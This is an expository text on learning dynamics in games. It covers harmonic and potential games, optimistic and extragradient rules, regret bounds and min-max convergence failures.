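Few normal-form games are monotone. The derivative of F, like the matrix J of gradient play, has zero diagonal blocks. Monotonicity requires its symmetric part to be positive semidefinite, and a positive semidefinite matrix with zero diagonal blocks is zero everywhere. The effects that any two players have on each other must therefore cancel exactly, whatever the others do. This rules out payoff terms that multiply three players' strategies, because each pair of the three players' coefficients would have to sum to zero, so all three would be zero.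 Apart from terms that do not affect incentives, the monotone normal-form games are thus networks in which every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

### Polymatrix and strategically zero-sum games

Such networks belong to the **polymatrix games** from the last section, in which each player uses the same strategy against all its neighbours. A polymatrix game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. A two-player game is **strategically zero-sum** if it gives the players the same incentives as some zero-sum game. For example, suppose each player in matching pennies also earns 1 whenever the opponent shows heads. The total payoff then varies between 0 and 2, but neither player can affect its own bonus, so their incentives are unchanged.

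*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) treated these classes together by using regret, which researchers had thought too coarse a measure for determining whether play settles. The analysis starts from the fact that the sum of the players' regrets in these games is never negative. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, a fixed strategy's total payoff over T rounds depends only on the opponents' average strategies. Each player's best fixed strategy earns at least as much as the player's average strategy would. If all players used their average strategies, their payoffs would add up to zero, as their actual payoffs do, so the total regret is at least zero.

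Optimistic rules also have an upper bound on regret. For optimistic mirror descent, a family that includes OGDA and OMWU, each player's regret is at most

Ω/η + η Σ‖u(t) − u(t−1)‖² − (1/(8η)) Σ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖²,

where u(t) is the vector of payoffs to the player's actions in round t, x(t) is its strategy, and Ω measures the range of the penalty. Payoffs change only when opponents move. If n players use a step size of at most 1/(4(n − 1)), adding up their bounds leaves the negative terms at least twice as large as the positive middle ones. Since the total regret cannot be negative, the squared movements of all players over all rounds add up to at most 16nΩ, however long they play.

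In at least one of T rounds, the players' squared movements add up to at most 16nΩ/T. With a smooth penalty, players who barely move are close to equilibrium, so within order 1/ε² rounds they reach an ε-equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. Despite the paper's title, this is a best-iterate guarantee. It allows players to use different penalties and prediction methods, whereas most last-iterate proofs require everyone to follow the same rule.

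The same inequality gives a weaker result in all other normal-form games. If play never comes near an equilibrium, the negative term keeps growing, and the players' total regret falls below zero in proportion to T. Their total payoff then exceeds the robust price of anarchy bound, the usual guarantee for players with no regret.

### General-sum bilinear games

More precise results exist for unconstrained bilinear games, in which the players choose any real vectors x and y and earn xᵀAy and xᵀBy. De Montbrun and Renault gave sufficient conditions for OGDA to converge to a Nash equilibrium when all the eigenvalues of BᵀA are real and negative. This eigenvalue condition is Selten's criterion in different notation.

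De Montbrun and Renault also studied games in which B is a multiple of A, including those where both players have the same payoff. In these games, OGDA either converges to a Nash equilibrium or drives both payoffs to infinity exponentially fast. If both players earn xy, play converges to (0, 0) only when it starts in exact balance, and otherwise x and y grow together. They regard this unbounded growth in payoffs as a form of coordination. When players choose probabilities instead of real numbers, the corresponding path ends at the boundary, often at a pure equilibrium.

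A variant called double OGDA finds a Nash equilibrium in every game of this kind. This works because x is part of an equilibrium exactly when it is optimal in the zero-sum game with matrix −B, and y is part of one exactly when it is optimal in the zero-sum game with matrix A. Computing each player's strategy therefore uses the opponent's payoffs, so double OGDA computes equilibria but is not an uncoupled learning rule.

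The general-sum theory can also speed up zero-sum problems. In the game x₁y₁ + 0.1x₂y₂, the weak second interaction slowed the optimistic rule. De Montbrun and Renault replace the second player's payoff −xᵀAy by −xᵀ(A†)ᵀy, where A† is the generalised inverse of A. In this game the new payoff is −x₁y₁ − 10x₂y₂. Compared with the first interaction, the second now has the first player reacting a tenth as strongly and the second player ten times as strongly. These factors cancel, so both eigenvalues become −1, and with η near ½ the distance to the solution is multiplied by about 0.71 per step. The method needs the generalised inverse, which is about as hard to compute as the solution.

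### Harmonic games

A game is **harmonic** if there is a positive weight μ_i(b) for every action b of every player i such that, at every action profile a,

Σ_i Σ_b μ_i(b) [u_i(a) − u_i(b, a₋ᵢ)] = 0,

where u_i is player i's payoff and (b, a₋ᵢ) is the profile a with player i switching to b. The weighted gains and losses from all one-player deviations cancel.

*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an army deciding whether to attack a fortress while the fortress decides whether to prepare its defences.

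| | Defend | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −3, 1 | 2, −4 |
| Stay away | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The weights are 1 for attacking and 5 for staying away, 2 for defending and 3 for leaving the fortress open. If the army attacks a defended fortress, it would gain 3 by staying away instead, and multiplying that gain by the weight for staying away gives 5 × 3 = 15. The fortress would lose 5 by leaving itself open, and multiplying that loss by the weight for leaving it open gives 3 × 5 = 15. The weighted gain and loss are also equal in the other three cells, although the two players' payoffs do not add up to a constant.

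Averaging the condition over mixed strategies gives an equivalent form. Let m_i be the sum of player i's weights and let q_i(b) = μ_i(b)/m_i, which is a mixed strategy. Then at every profile x,

Σ_i m_i ⟨v_i(x), x_i − q_i⟩ = 0,

where v_i(x) lists the payoffs to player i's actions against the others' strategies in x. If everyone except player i uses q, all the other terms vanish, so each of player i's strategies must earn the same as q_i. The profile q is therefore an interior Nash equilibrium. In the siege game, the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5.

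If we drop the weights from this condition and, for costs, replace "= 0" with "≥ 0", we get the **Minty condition**, under which a gradient step from any point does not increase the distance to q, to first order. Monotone games satisfy it at every equilibrium. Harmonic games satisfy a weighted version with equality, so in a suitably weighted space the payoff arrow is always perpendicular to the line back to q, as in the game f = xy.

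A two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, with the equilibrium probabilities as the weights. Zero-sum games whose only equilibria are pure are not harmonic. The coordination game is also not harmonic, despite having an interior equilibrium, because both players want to move in the same direction.

The ring game is harmonic with equal weights. To see what unequal weights add, change the costs to

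r₁(6r₂ − 4r₃), r₂(4r₃ − 3r₁) and r₃(3r₁ − 6r₂).

Players 1, 2 and 3 now affect the others with strengths 3, 6 and 4. Lazarsfeld and colleagues use this example because the game is still harmonic but no longer constant-sum or monotone. At r = (0.5, −0.5, 0), a small gradient step increases the ordinary distance to the equilibrium (0, 0, 0) but does not change the weighted squared distance 3r₁² + 6r₂² + 4r₃² to first order.

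### Why energy stays constant in continuous time and falls under optimism

The energy that explained the slowness of OMWU extends to harmonic games and to the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family. Let S_i be player i's vector of scores, and let H_i be the convex function whose gradient at S_i is the player's strategy x_i. Define the energy

E = Σ_i m_i [H_i(S_i) − ⟨S_i, q_i⟩].

The gradient of E with respect to S_i is m_i(x_i − q_i). In continuous time, the scores change at the rate v_i(x), so E changes at the rate Σ_i m_i⟨v_i(x), x_i − q_i⟩, which is always zero in a harmonic game. With the entropy penalty, this means that the product of all the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, stays constant. If the army attacks with probability x and the fortress defends with probability y, the replicator dynamics conserve

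x(1 − x)⁵y²(1 − y)³.

In matching pennies all the weights are equal, and the formula reduces to H = p(1 − p)q(1 − q). Legacci and colleagues used the conserved energy to prove that, under every rule in the family, almost every continuous-time path in every harmonic game keeps returning close to its starting point.

The energy is also convex, which is why a plain discrete step cannot lower it and a proximal step cannot raise it. Over one step, a convex function changes by at least the inner product of the step with the gradient at the start, and by at most the inner product of the step with the gradient at the end. In a harmonic game, the first product is zero for a plain step and the second is zero for a proximal step.

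Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the energy lost under the optimistic and extragradient rules. With the entropy penalty and small η, each step after the first lowers the energy by between ⅛ and ⅞ of η² Σ_i m_i Var_i, where Var_i is the same payoff variance as in two-player games. This variance is again small near the boundary, so OMWU has slow phases in harmonic games too.

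### Convergence in harmonic games

Legacci and colleagues proved that, with small enough constant steps, both the optimistic and the extragradient forms of follow-the-regularised-leader converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every harmonic game, even when different players use different forms. Each player's regret stays below a constant, whereas the best known bounds for general games grow with a power of log T. The result was surprising because harmonic games lack the convex structure that earlier proofs had used, and even their set of equilibria need not be convex.

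A three-player example from Lazarsfeld and colleagues shows that the midpoint of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. The costs are r₁r₂r₃ for player 1, −r₁r₂r₃ for player 2 and r₁r₂ for player 3. Player 3 cannot affect its own cost and never moves, so players 1 and 2 play matching pennies with stakes set by r₃. A profile is an equilibrium if r₁ = r₂ = 0 or if r₃ = 0. The profiles (0, 0, ½) and (½, 0, 0) are therefore both equilibria, but halfway between them player 2 could lower its cost by changing r₂.

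Legacci and colleagues gave no rate, and their theorem does not say which equilibrium play approaches. In October 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues answered both questions. For the entropy penalty and some others, the optimistic and extragradient rules converge to a single equilibrium w, and their Bregman divergence from it after t steps is at most a constant times

exp(−γη²t).

The Bregman divergence is a measure of distance defined by the penalty. For entropy, it is the KL divergence. The constant γ is positive but depends on the game, the penalty and the starting point.

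The theorem needs a regularity condition: near every equilibrium the players can reach from their starting point, a small change in their scores must change their payoff differences by a proportional amount. Every harmonic polymatrix game meets this condition. In the three-player example, it holds unless r₃ starts at exactly zero, in which case the payoff differences of players 1 and 2 are zero and no one moves. If r₃ starts at 0.01, their payoff differences are a hundredth as large as at full stakes, and near the equilibrium γ is smaller by a factor of 10,000. No single rate can hold for all starting points in this game.

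The proof also requires a very small step size η, at most 1/(880LBωκ), where L, B and ω are constants of the game and the penalty that are at least 1, and κ is the largest m_i divided by the smallest. Even in the best case, η² is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound shrinks by a factor of e only once every 774,400/γ steps. The theorem establishes the form of the convergence, but its constants are too pessimistic to predict how long players will take.

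Among the equilibria that satisfy the weighted Minty equality, the limit is the one closest to the starting point in a divergence that weights each player's part by m_i. In the ring game with weights 3, 6 and 4, the equilibria are the profiles with 3r₁ = 6r₂ = 4r₃. The three players' payoff differences always sum to zero, so with equal step sizes OMWU leaves the sum of their log-odds unchanged. If player 1 starts by showing heads with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.5, the log-odds sum to ln 9. Only one equilibrium has that sum, so the probabilities of heads converge to about 0.73, 0.62 and 0.67.

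Under the plain rule, play moves away from equilibrium instead. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in harmonic polymatrix games, the divergence of play from any interior equilibrium grows by a factor of at least 1 + βη² per step, up to a constant, until play leaves any chosen neighbourhood of that equilibrium. The positive constant β depends on the game, the starting point and the neighbourhood. The theorem covers only polymatrix games, so it does not apply to the example with r₁r₂r₃.

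### Potential games

In a **potential game**, there is a single function Φ of all the players' strategies such that whenever one player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. If both players earn 1 when their coins match, Φ is that common payoff. Traffic games in which drivers choose among congested roads are also potential games. Each player's gradient is its part of the gradient of Φ, so the players are all climbing the same function. The matrix J near an equilibrium is therefore symmetric and has real eigenvalues, so there is no rotation for a forecast to damp.

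With a small enough step size, each step of plain gradient play raises the potential Φ by at least a constant multiple of the squared distance moved. Φ is bounded, so the steps must eventually become small, and small steps mean that the players are near an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) proved that mirror descent with smooth penalties, which includes plain gradient play, reaches an ε-equilibrium within order 1/ε² rounds, even if the players use different penalties. They also proved that optimistic variants keep each player's regret below a constant, so anticipation does not harm the players, but convergence does not require it.

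Rules that add up all past payoffs have more difficulty reaching equilibrium. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that with small steps these rules also never lower Φ. But a strategy can stay still far from equilibrium while new payoffs cancel old ones, as in the game where OMWU gets stuck. The paper chains such delays to build two-player potential games, with m actions per player, in which follow-the-regularised-leader, including MWU, can need a number of rounds exponential in m log m. Gradient descent avoids this because, like OGDA, it discards old payoffs.

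Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the rule with a quadratic penalty converges to a Nash equilibrium in every finite potential game. They also constructed a smooth function, not the potential of any finite game, on which the same rule raises the objective forever without approaching a stationary point. The congestion games in which large steps make MWU chaotic are also potential games.

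### Games that mix the two

Ozan Candogan and colleagues proved in 2011 that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game with equal weights. Joseph Abdou and colleagues extended this in 2022 to any fixed choice of weights. The split is unique up to payoff changes that don't affect incentives. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) describes the two classes as orthogonal subspaces, with continuous-time learning increasing a function in potential games and conserving one in harmonic games.

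The split into potential and harmonic components depends on the weights. The siege game is purely harmonic with its own weights, but not with equal ones. When the army attacks a defended fortress, the army would gain 3 by deviating, and the fortress would lose 5 by deviating. With equal weights these do not cancel, so part of the game falls into the potential component. A large potential component therefore need not mean that the players' interests are aligned.

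Payoffs add up across the two parts, but stability does not. In a 2×2 game, let s be the strength of the potential interaction and k that of the harmonic one, with equal weights. Near an interior equilibrium, gradient play follows

du/dt = (s + k)v and dv/dt = (s − k)u,

so its eigenvalues are ±√(s² − k²). If the harmonic part is stronger, play rotates and a short forecast makes it converge. If the potential part is stronger, play leaves the mixed equilibrium along one direction.

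With three actions, comparing the strengths of the potential and harmonic parts no longer shows whether the optimistic rule converges. In Shapley's game, these strengths are ½ and 0.866, the real and imaginary parts of the growing eigenvalues. The harmonic part is stronger, but the optimistic rule never converges.

Results for games close to potential games are partial. The 2022 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues shows that mirror descent in these games converges to approximate equilibria, with an error that depends on how close the game is to a potential game. Lazarsfeld and colleagues leave open whether their energy method extends to general games through the split.

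The table collects the guarantees for discrete steps. "Best iterate" means that some round up to T is close to equilibrium.

| Class of games | Rule | Kind of convergence | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, strategies without a boundary | optimistic gradient | last iterate | 1/√T | Golowich and colleagues |
| Monotone, any convex strategy sets | extragradient, optimistic gradient | last iterate | 1/√T | Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng |
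| Monotone | accelerated optimistic gradient | last iterate | 1/T | Cai and Zheng |
| Constant-sum polymatrix, strategically zero-sum | optimistic mirror descent, smooth penalty | best iterate | 1/√T | Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022 |
| Bilinear, B a multiple of A, no boundary | optimistic gradient | last iterate, or payoffs grow without limit | exponential | de Montbrun and Renault |
| Harmonic | optimistic and extragradient follow-the-regularised-leader | last iterate, to the set of equilibria | none given | Legacci and colleagues |
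| Harmonic, with the regularity condition | the same, with entropy and similar penalties | last iterate, to one equilibrium | exponential, depends on game and start | Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
| Harmonic polymatrix | plain follow-the-regularised-leader | moves away from interior equilibria | geometric | Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
| Potential | plain gradient play, mirror descent with smooth penalty | best iterate | 1/√T | Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022 |
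| Potential | plain follow-the-regularised-leader | Φ never falls | can take exponentially many rounds | Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026 |

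## Where do optimistic and extragradient rules fail?

Optimistic and extragradient rules converge in zero-sum, monotone and harmonic games, but most finite games belong to none of these classes. In Shapley's game, for example, the optimistic rule moves nearby play away from the equilibrium at every step size.

### Low regret without convergence

Players whose strategies never settle can still have low regret, in which case their joint play approximates a **coarse correlated equilibrium**, a distribution over action profiles from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one action. In an ε-approximate one, no player would gain more than ε. If a is a profile drawn from the distribution, then for every player i and action b,

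E[u_i(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[u_i(a)] + ε.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this with ε = 0, but the distribution can also correlate the players' actions. Suppose two players want their coins to match, and both show heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. Their joint play puts probability ½ on two heads and ½ on two tails. Neither would gain by switching to always heads or always tails, because the coins would then match only half the time. Averaging each player's strategy separately would lose this correlation, since two independent fair coins match only half the time.

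Ha (2026) states in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that if we pick one of the T rounds at random and draw actions from the strategies played in that round, the most any player could gain by committing to one action is exactly the largest regret among the players, divided by T. A regret bound therefore gives a rate of convergence to coarse correlated equilibria.

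Against arbitrary opponents, no rule can guarantee regret below order √T. Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues showed in 2015 that optimistic players can guarantee lower regret when they play each other. Their proof uses the regret inequality for optimistic mirror descent from the last section. Strategies move by order η per round, so payoffs also change by order η, and the inequality's positive middle term sums to at most order η³T. Regret is therefore at most of order 1/η + η³T, which is smallest, at order T^(1/4), when η is T^(−1/4). In 2020, Xi Chen and Binghui Peng lowered the exponent to 1/6 for two players.

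In 2021 Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich brought the bound for OMWU, which this literature calls Optimistic Hedge, down to order log⁴T. They used a sharper inequality for a player with d actions,

regret ≤ (ln d)/η + (2η/3)D − (η/3)V.

D adds up the variance of the change in payoffs from one round to the next, so it measures how wrong the forecasts are. V adds up the variance of the payoffs themselves. If D is at most half of V, the last two terms cancel and only (ln d)/η remains. This happens when payoffs vary slowly, which the proof shows is the case when every player uses OMWU with small steps. With n players, taking differences between successive payoffs k times gives values that shrink roughly like (nη)^k, and a sequence with tiny high-order differences has little fast oscillation.

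Ha sharpened these estimates to order √n log d log T, using a step size of order 1/(√n log T). This improvement matters because, ignoring constants, log T falls below T^(1/4) after about 5,500 rounds, whereas log⁴T does so only after about 10²⁹.

### When the forecast is out of phase

These bounds depend on the payoffs changing slowly, and in games with three or more players they need not. Suppose a player chooses between two actions, and let f(t) be the payoff advantage of the first over the second in round t. The advantage oscillates around zero, so either action alone breaks even in the long run. Let S(t) be the sum of the advantages up to round t. For small η, OMWU puts extra probability of about (η/4)[S(t−1) + f(t−1)] on the first action, so compared with an even mixture the player gains

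(η/4) f(t)[S(t−1) + f(t−1)].

The product f(t)S(t−1) averages −½ times the mean of f², because S(t)² = S(t−1)² + 2f(t)S(t−1) + f(t)² and S² returns to its old value after each cycle. If f is a wave that turns through an angle ω per round, f(t)f(t−1) averages cos ω times the mean of f². The average gain per round is therefore

(η/4)(cos ω − ½) × (mean of f²).

The −½ is the loss from reacting late, which plain MWU also suffers, and cos ω comes from the forecast. If the wave has a period longer than six rounds, cos ω is above ½ and the forecast more than makes up for the delay. If the period is shorter than six, the player loses in every cycle while each fixed action breaks even, so regret grows in proportion to T. With a period of four, the player favours an action most strongly one round after it was good, and still favours it in the next round, when it is bad.

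Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, found the same factor and built a three-player game that produces such a wave. Players 1 and 2 ignore player 3, who reacts to their cycle. Small steps produce only slow cycles, so the game speeds the cycle up in stages. The actions of players 1 and 2 come in blocks of eight. The first block rotates slowly, and the payoffs in each later block depend on a combination of the previous block's probabilities that oscillates twice as fast. The probabilities of opposite actions in a block rise and fall in turn, so adding them cancels the original oscillation and leaves a smaller one at double the frequency. Player 3 reacts to the last block, which has period four.

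About log₂(1/η) blocks are enough, so for any step size down to order d·2^(−d/8), some game with d actions per player makes the rule fail. At smaller steps, the term (ln d)/η is exponentially large in d, since a player starting from uniform strategies takes that long to learn even a constant payoff. For every step size up to a fixed limit, some three-player game therefore has regret of order 2^(d/8), up to a factor of (log d)/d. This does not contradict Ha's logarithmic bound, which uses a step size that shrinks as the horizon T grows. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) gives a bound that does not grow with T but does not specify how it depends on the size of the game. The example shows that this dependence must be exponential.

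Two players cannot produce this effect when η is at most a constant divided by d. Player 2's payoffs change only when player 1 moves, and player 1 moves only when its own payoffs differ across actions, so the forecast errors stay small compared with the payoffs. Dagan and colleagues proved that each player's regret is then at most (ln d)/η + η, however long they play. This argument fails with a third player because players 2 and 3 can keep each other moving.

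Two repairs work for any number of players. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, replace the one-step forecast with one that uses the last n + 1 payoff vectors, giving older ones less weight. The rule remains uncoupled and keeps regret constant in every finite game. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, keep the one-step forecast and change the step size. Each player slows down when its regret moves far from zero in either direction, so a player who is doing unusually well stops disturbing the others. They measure regret against a smoothed mixture of actions. With ordinary regret, losses on bad actions would raise regret and shorten the steps, keeping the player on those actions for longer. They prove that the version with ordinary regret can have linear regret.

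| Rule | Regret of each player, up to constants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic mirror descent | √n log d · T^(1/4) | Syrgkanis and colleagues |
| OMWU | n log d · log⁴T | Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich |
| OMWU, step size set from T | √n log d · log T | Ha |
| OMWU, two players | d log d | Dagan and colleagues |
| OMWU, three players, any fixed small step | at least (log d/d) · 2^(d/8) in some games | Dagan and colleagues |
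| Higher-order forecast | n³ log²d | Abbadi and colleagues |
| OMWU with cautious steps | √n log d | Ha and Luo |

The constants behind the last two rows are large. For three players with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Ha and Luo's bound is about 6,100. Regret can't exceed the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative for the first 6,100 rounds. The classical bound for plain MWU, √(½T ln d), is smaller until about round 100 million. But in Ha and Luo's simulations, the cautious rule had far lower regret than OMWU with constant steps, whose regret grew exponentially with both the number of players and the number of actions.

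### Near a Nash equilibrium, or better off than with any fixed action

When optimistic play stays away from Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, its average is a strong coarse correlated equilibrium. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*. For a small ε, a step size of order ε² and a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, either play is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in some round, or the average joint play is an equilibrium in which committing to any fixed action would lower a player's utility by at least an amount polynomial in ε.

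When optimistic play with a smooth penalty stays away from equilibrium, the players' total regret falls below zero, as in the last section. In a two-player game, neither player can move much over time without the other moving too, so each player's own regret also falls below zero in proportion to T. This link breaks down with three or more players. The observer in Dagan and colleagues' game, a third player using OMWU, has regret that grows without limit. The theorem does not cover OMWU even with two players, because the entropy penalty is not smooth at the boundary.

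In Shapley's game, both players earn more by cycling than they would at the Nash equilibrium they fail to reach. Each player earns ⅓ at the equilibrium. Best replies lead play round six action profiles, in each of which exactly one player earns 1, so each player averages ½ if play spends equal time in all six. A player who committed to one action would earn only ⅓, which is ⅙ less than the average from cycling.

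The theorem does not guarantee good outcomes in general. Anagnostides and colleagues found bilinear games, with strategies confined to balls of radius R, in which the optimistic gradient rule always converges to an equilibrium with a total payoff of zero, although another equilibrium has a total payoff of at least 2R². They also showed that the rule can diverge in games arbitrarily close to zero-sum. For example, let player 1 earn x₁y₁ + δx₂y₂ and player 2 earn −x₁y₁ + δx₂y₂, with δ > 0. For small δ the payoffs almost cancel, but the players' interests in x₂ and y₂ are aligned. The optimistic rule multiplies any nonzero x₂ + y₂ by about 1 + ηδ per step, so play diverges however small δ is. Changing the sign of δx₂y₂ in player 2's payoff makes the game exactly zero-sum, and play converges.

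### Stable points that solve nothing

Training neural networks against each other, as in generative adversarial networks, is a zero-sum game, but f is usually neither convex in x nor concave in y. In that case, the best one can hope for is a **local min-max point**, where neither player gains by making a small move while the other stays still. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, asked whether the points that attract GDA and OGDA are local min-max points.

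A quadratic f with one variable per player is enough to see the answer. Let

f(x, y) = ½ax² + bxy + ½cy²,

where x minimises and y maximises. The origin is a strict local min-max point when a is positive and c is negative. Gradient play follows dx/dt = −ax − by and dy/dt = bx + cy, and its two eigenvalues have sum c − a and product b² − ac. They have negative real parts exactly when the sum is negative and the product is positive. If the sum is zero and the product positive, play rotates as in the xy game, so GDA spirals out and the optimistic rule spirals in.

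| Property of the origin | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strict local min-max point | a > 0 and c < 0 |
| Attracts GDA with small steps | c < a and b² > ac |
| Attracts the optimistic rule with small steps | c ≤ a and b² > ac |

Each condition includes the one above it. With a = −1, b = 2 and c = −3, GDA converges to the origin even though f is concave in x, so the minimising player would gain by moving in either direction if y stayed fixed. The origin is stable because y follows x. If x moves to the right, y soon moves two thirds as far, and x then gains by moving back.

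With a = c = 1 and b = 2, the maximising player is at a local minimum of its payoff, so it could do better by moving. At η = 0.1, GDA multiplies the distance to this point by 1.015 per step and so moves away from it, while the optimistic rule multiplies the distance by 0.984 and converges to it.

Daskalakis and Panageas proved these inclusions for any twice-differentiable f whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Every local min-max point attracts GDA for small enough steps if no eigenvalue there is purely imaginary. Every point that is stable under GDA with η below 1/(2L) is also stable under OGDA. They also proved that GDA and OGDA avoid their unstable points from almost every starting point, though the OGDA result requires an extra condition on f. When optimistic training settles, the user therefore knows that the point is stable, but still has to check each player's curvature to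 find out whether it is a solution.

### Cycles that attract anticipatory players

Play may also fail to settle at any point. Add a small term to the xy game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴).

The only critical point, where both gradients vanish, is the origin. Under continuous gradient play, the squared distance R² = x² + y² changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius R, y² averages R²/2 and y⁴ averages 3R⁴/8, so for small ε the rate averages

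εR²(1 − ¾R²).

Play moves outwards when R is below √(4/3), about 1.15, and inwards when R is above it. From every starting point except the origin, it ends up on a cycle of about that radius.

An optimistic or extragradient step adds the damping of the xy game, which reduces R² by about η²R² per step, or ηR² per unit of time. The cycle's squared radius then becomes (4/3)(1 − η/ε), so play still cycles endlessly when η is less than ε. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the radius is still about 1.1. If η is greater than ε, the cycle disappears and play converges to the origin, which is not a solution because the maximising player is at a local minimum there.

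Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, proved that such failures affect a family of rules that includes GDA, proximal point, extragradient and the optimistic rule, along with versions in which players alternate or average their moves. They assume that the steps shrink over time, so the trial point approaches the current point and the correction that distinguishes extragradient from GDA shrinks with the step. In the long run, every rule in the family follows the same continuous-time gradient dynamics. Any set that attracts nearby trajectories of those dynamics also attracts play that starts nearby under these rules, with high probability. The set need not contain a critical point, and the paper gives almost bilinear examples in which it is a cycle that attracts play from everywhere.

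Changing the sign of ε produces another of their cases. The origin is now a true local min-max point and attracts play from nearby, but the cycle around it repels play, so players who start outside the cycle spiral away from the solution. Hsieh and colleagues showed that when the gradients are noisy enough, players can miss a solution surrounded by such a cycle with high probability.

Conditions weaker than monotonicity can restore convergence. One is a relaxed form of the Minty condition from the last section, which allows a limited violation at a fixed solution z*:

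⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖².

Take a trial step of length α to w = z − αF(z), then a real step of length η. Expanding the square gives

‖z′ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(w), w − z*⟩ − 2ηα⟨F(w), F(z)⟩ + η²‖F(w)‖².

If α is small enough that F(w) is close to F(z), the squared distance changes by at most about η(ρ + η − 2α)‖F(w)‖². It falls as long as ρ is below 2α − η, so a longer trial step allows a larger violation. But the trial step cannot be much longer than 1/L, or F(w) would no longer be close to F(z). Jelena Diakonikolas, Constantinos Daskalakis and Michael Jordan introduced this condition in 2021. They proved that under it, extragradient with a trial step longer than the real one finds points where the gradient nearly vanishes.

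The example above meets the condition at the origin with ρ = 2ε, so a long enough trial step removes the cycle. Play then converges to the origin, but the origin does not solve the problem. Minty-type conditions restore convergence to a critical point, which may or may not be a local min-max. No rule is likely to find a solution quickly in general. De Montbrun and Renault cite a proof that finding even an approximate local min-max equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria of general games.

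### Why noise undoes the damping

In practice players often estimate their gradients from samples. Suppose that in the game f = xy each measured gradient contains an independent random error with mean zero and mean square σ². Extragradient with trial step α and real step η then gives an expected squared distance from equilibrium of

[(1 − ηα)² + η²]·(old squared distance) + η²σ²(1 + α²).

When α = η, each step's damping removes a fraction of about η² of the squared distance to the equilibrium, and the noise adds about η²σ². They balance when the squared distance is about σ², whatever η is. In ordinary minimisation, the pull towards the solution is of order η and the noise of order η², so smaller steps bring the learner closer. Here both are of order η², so smaller steps slow the approach but leave the learner at about the same final distance from the equilibrium.

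Shrinking the steps over time does not help either when α = η. The noise dies out only if the sum of all η² is finite, but the damping brings play all the way to equilibrium only if the sum of all ηα is infinite, and these are the same sum.

*Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) uses a trial step α that is longer than the real step η. When η is small and α is not, the squared distance to equilibrium settles at about ησ²(1 + α²)/(2α), which shrinks with η. With η = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the typical distance is about 0.11σ, compared with σ when both steps are 0.01. The players take the trial step only to measure a gradient, so its noise is multiplied by η before it reaches the real strategies, while its length still provides the damping. When gradients are nonlinear, noise at the trial point also biases the second gradient. The proof controls this error by shrinking the trial steps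 too, but more slowly than the real steps. For example, trial steps of t^(−0.3) and real steps of t^(−0.6) meet these requirements.

Hsieh and colleagues mention reducing the variance of the gradient estimates and adapting the step sizes as two other remedies for bilinear problems. Noise also removes the constant regret described earlier. Abbadi and colleagues assume that players see their exact expected payoff for every action, and note that without this information, known lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases.

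### Players who see only their own payoffs

Under **bandit feedback**, a player learns only the payoff of the action it just played. It can estimate the others only by playing them, including actions that are bad at equilibrium. This exploration does little harm to an average over many rounds, but last-iterate convergence requires the current strategy to be good in every round. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies this conflict for uncoupled players in zero-sum matrix games. With exact payoff vectors, mirror descent's last iterate can converge exponentially while its average converges at 1/T, but with bandit feedback it is harder to make the last iterate converge than the average.

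Cai, Luo and colleagues extended their construction for playing averages to bandit feedback, and improved the last-iterate rate from T^(−1/8) to T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, reached T^(−1/4) for players who choose points from arbitrary bounded convex sets and observe the resulting payoff. This differs slightly from the setting of Cai, Luo and colleagues, where players observe the payoff of a randomly drawn action.

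The exponent comes from the length of the method's phases. In phase t, both players stay close to the average of their first t private strategies, exploring slightly, and estimate their payoffs against the opponent's average. They then recover the payoffs against the opponent's latest private strategy, as in the construction for exact payoffs. This multiplies the estimation error by about t, so phase t has to last about t³ rounds. After t phases, about t⁴/4 rounds have passed and the average strategies have a gap of order 1/t, so the gap after k rounds is of order k^(−1/4).

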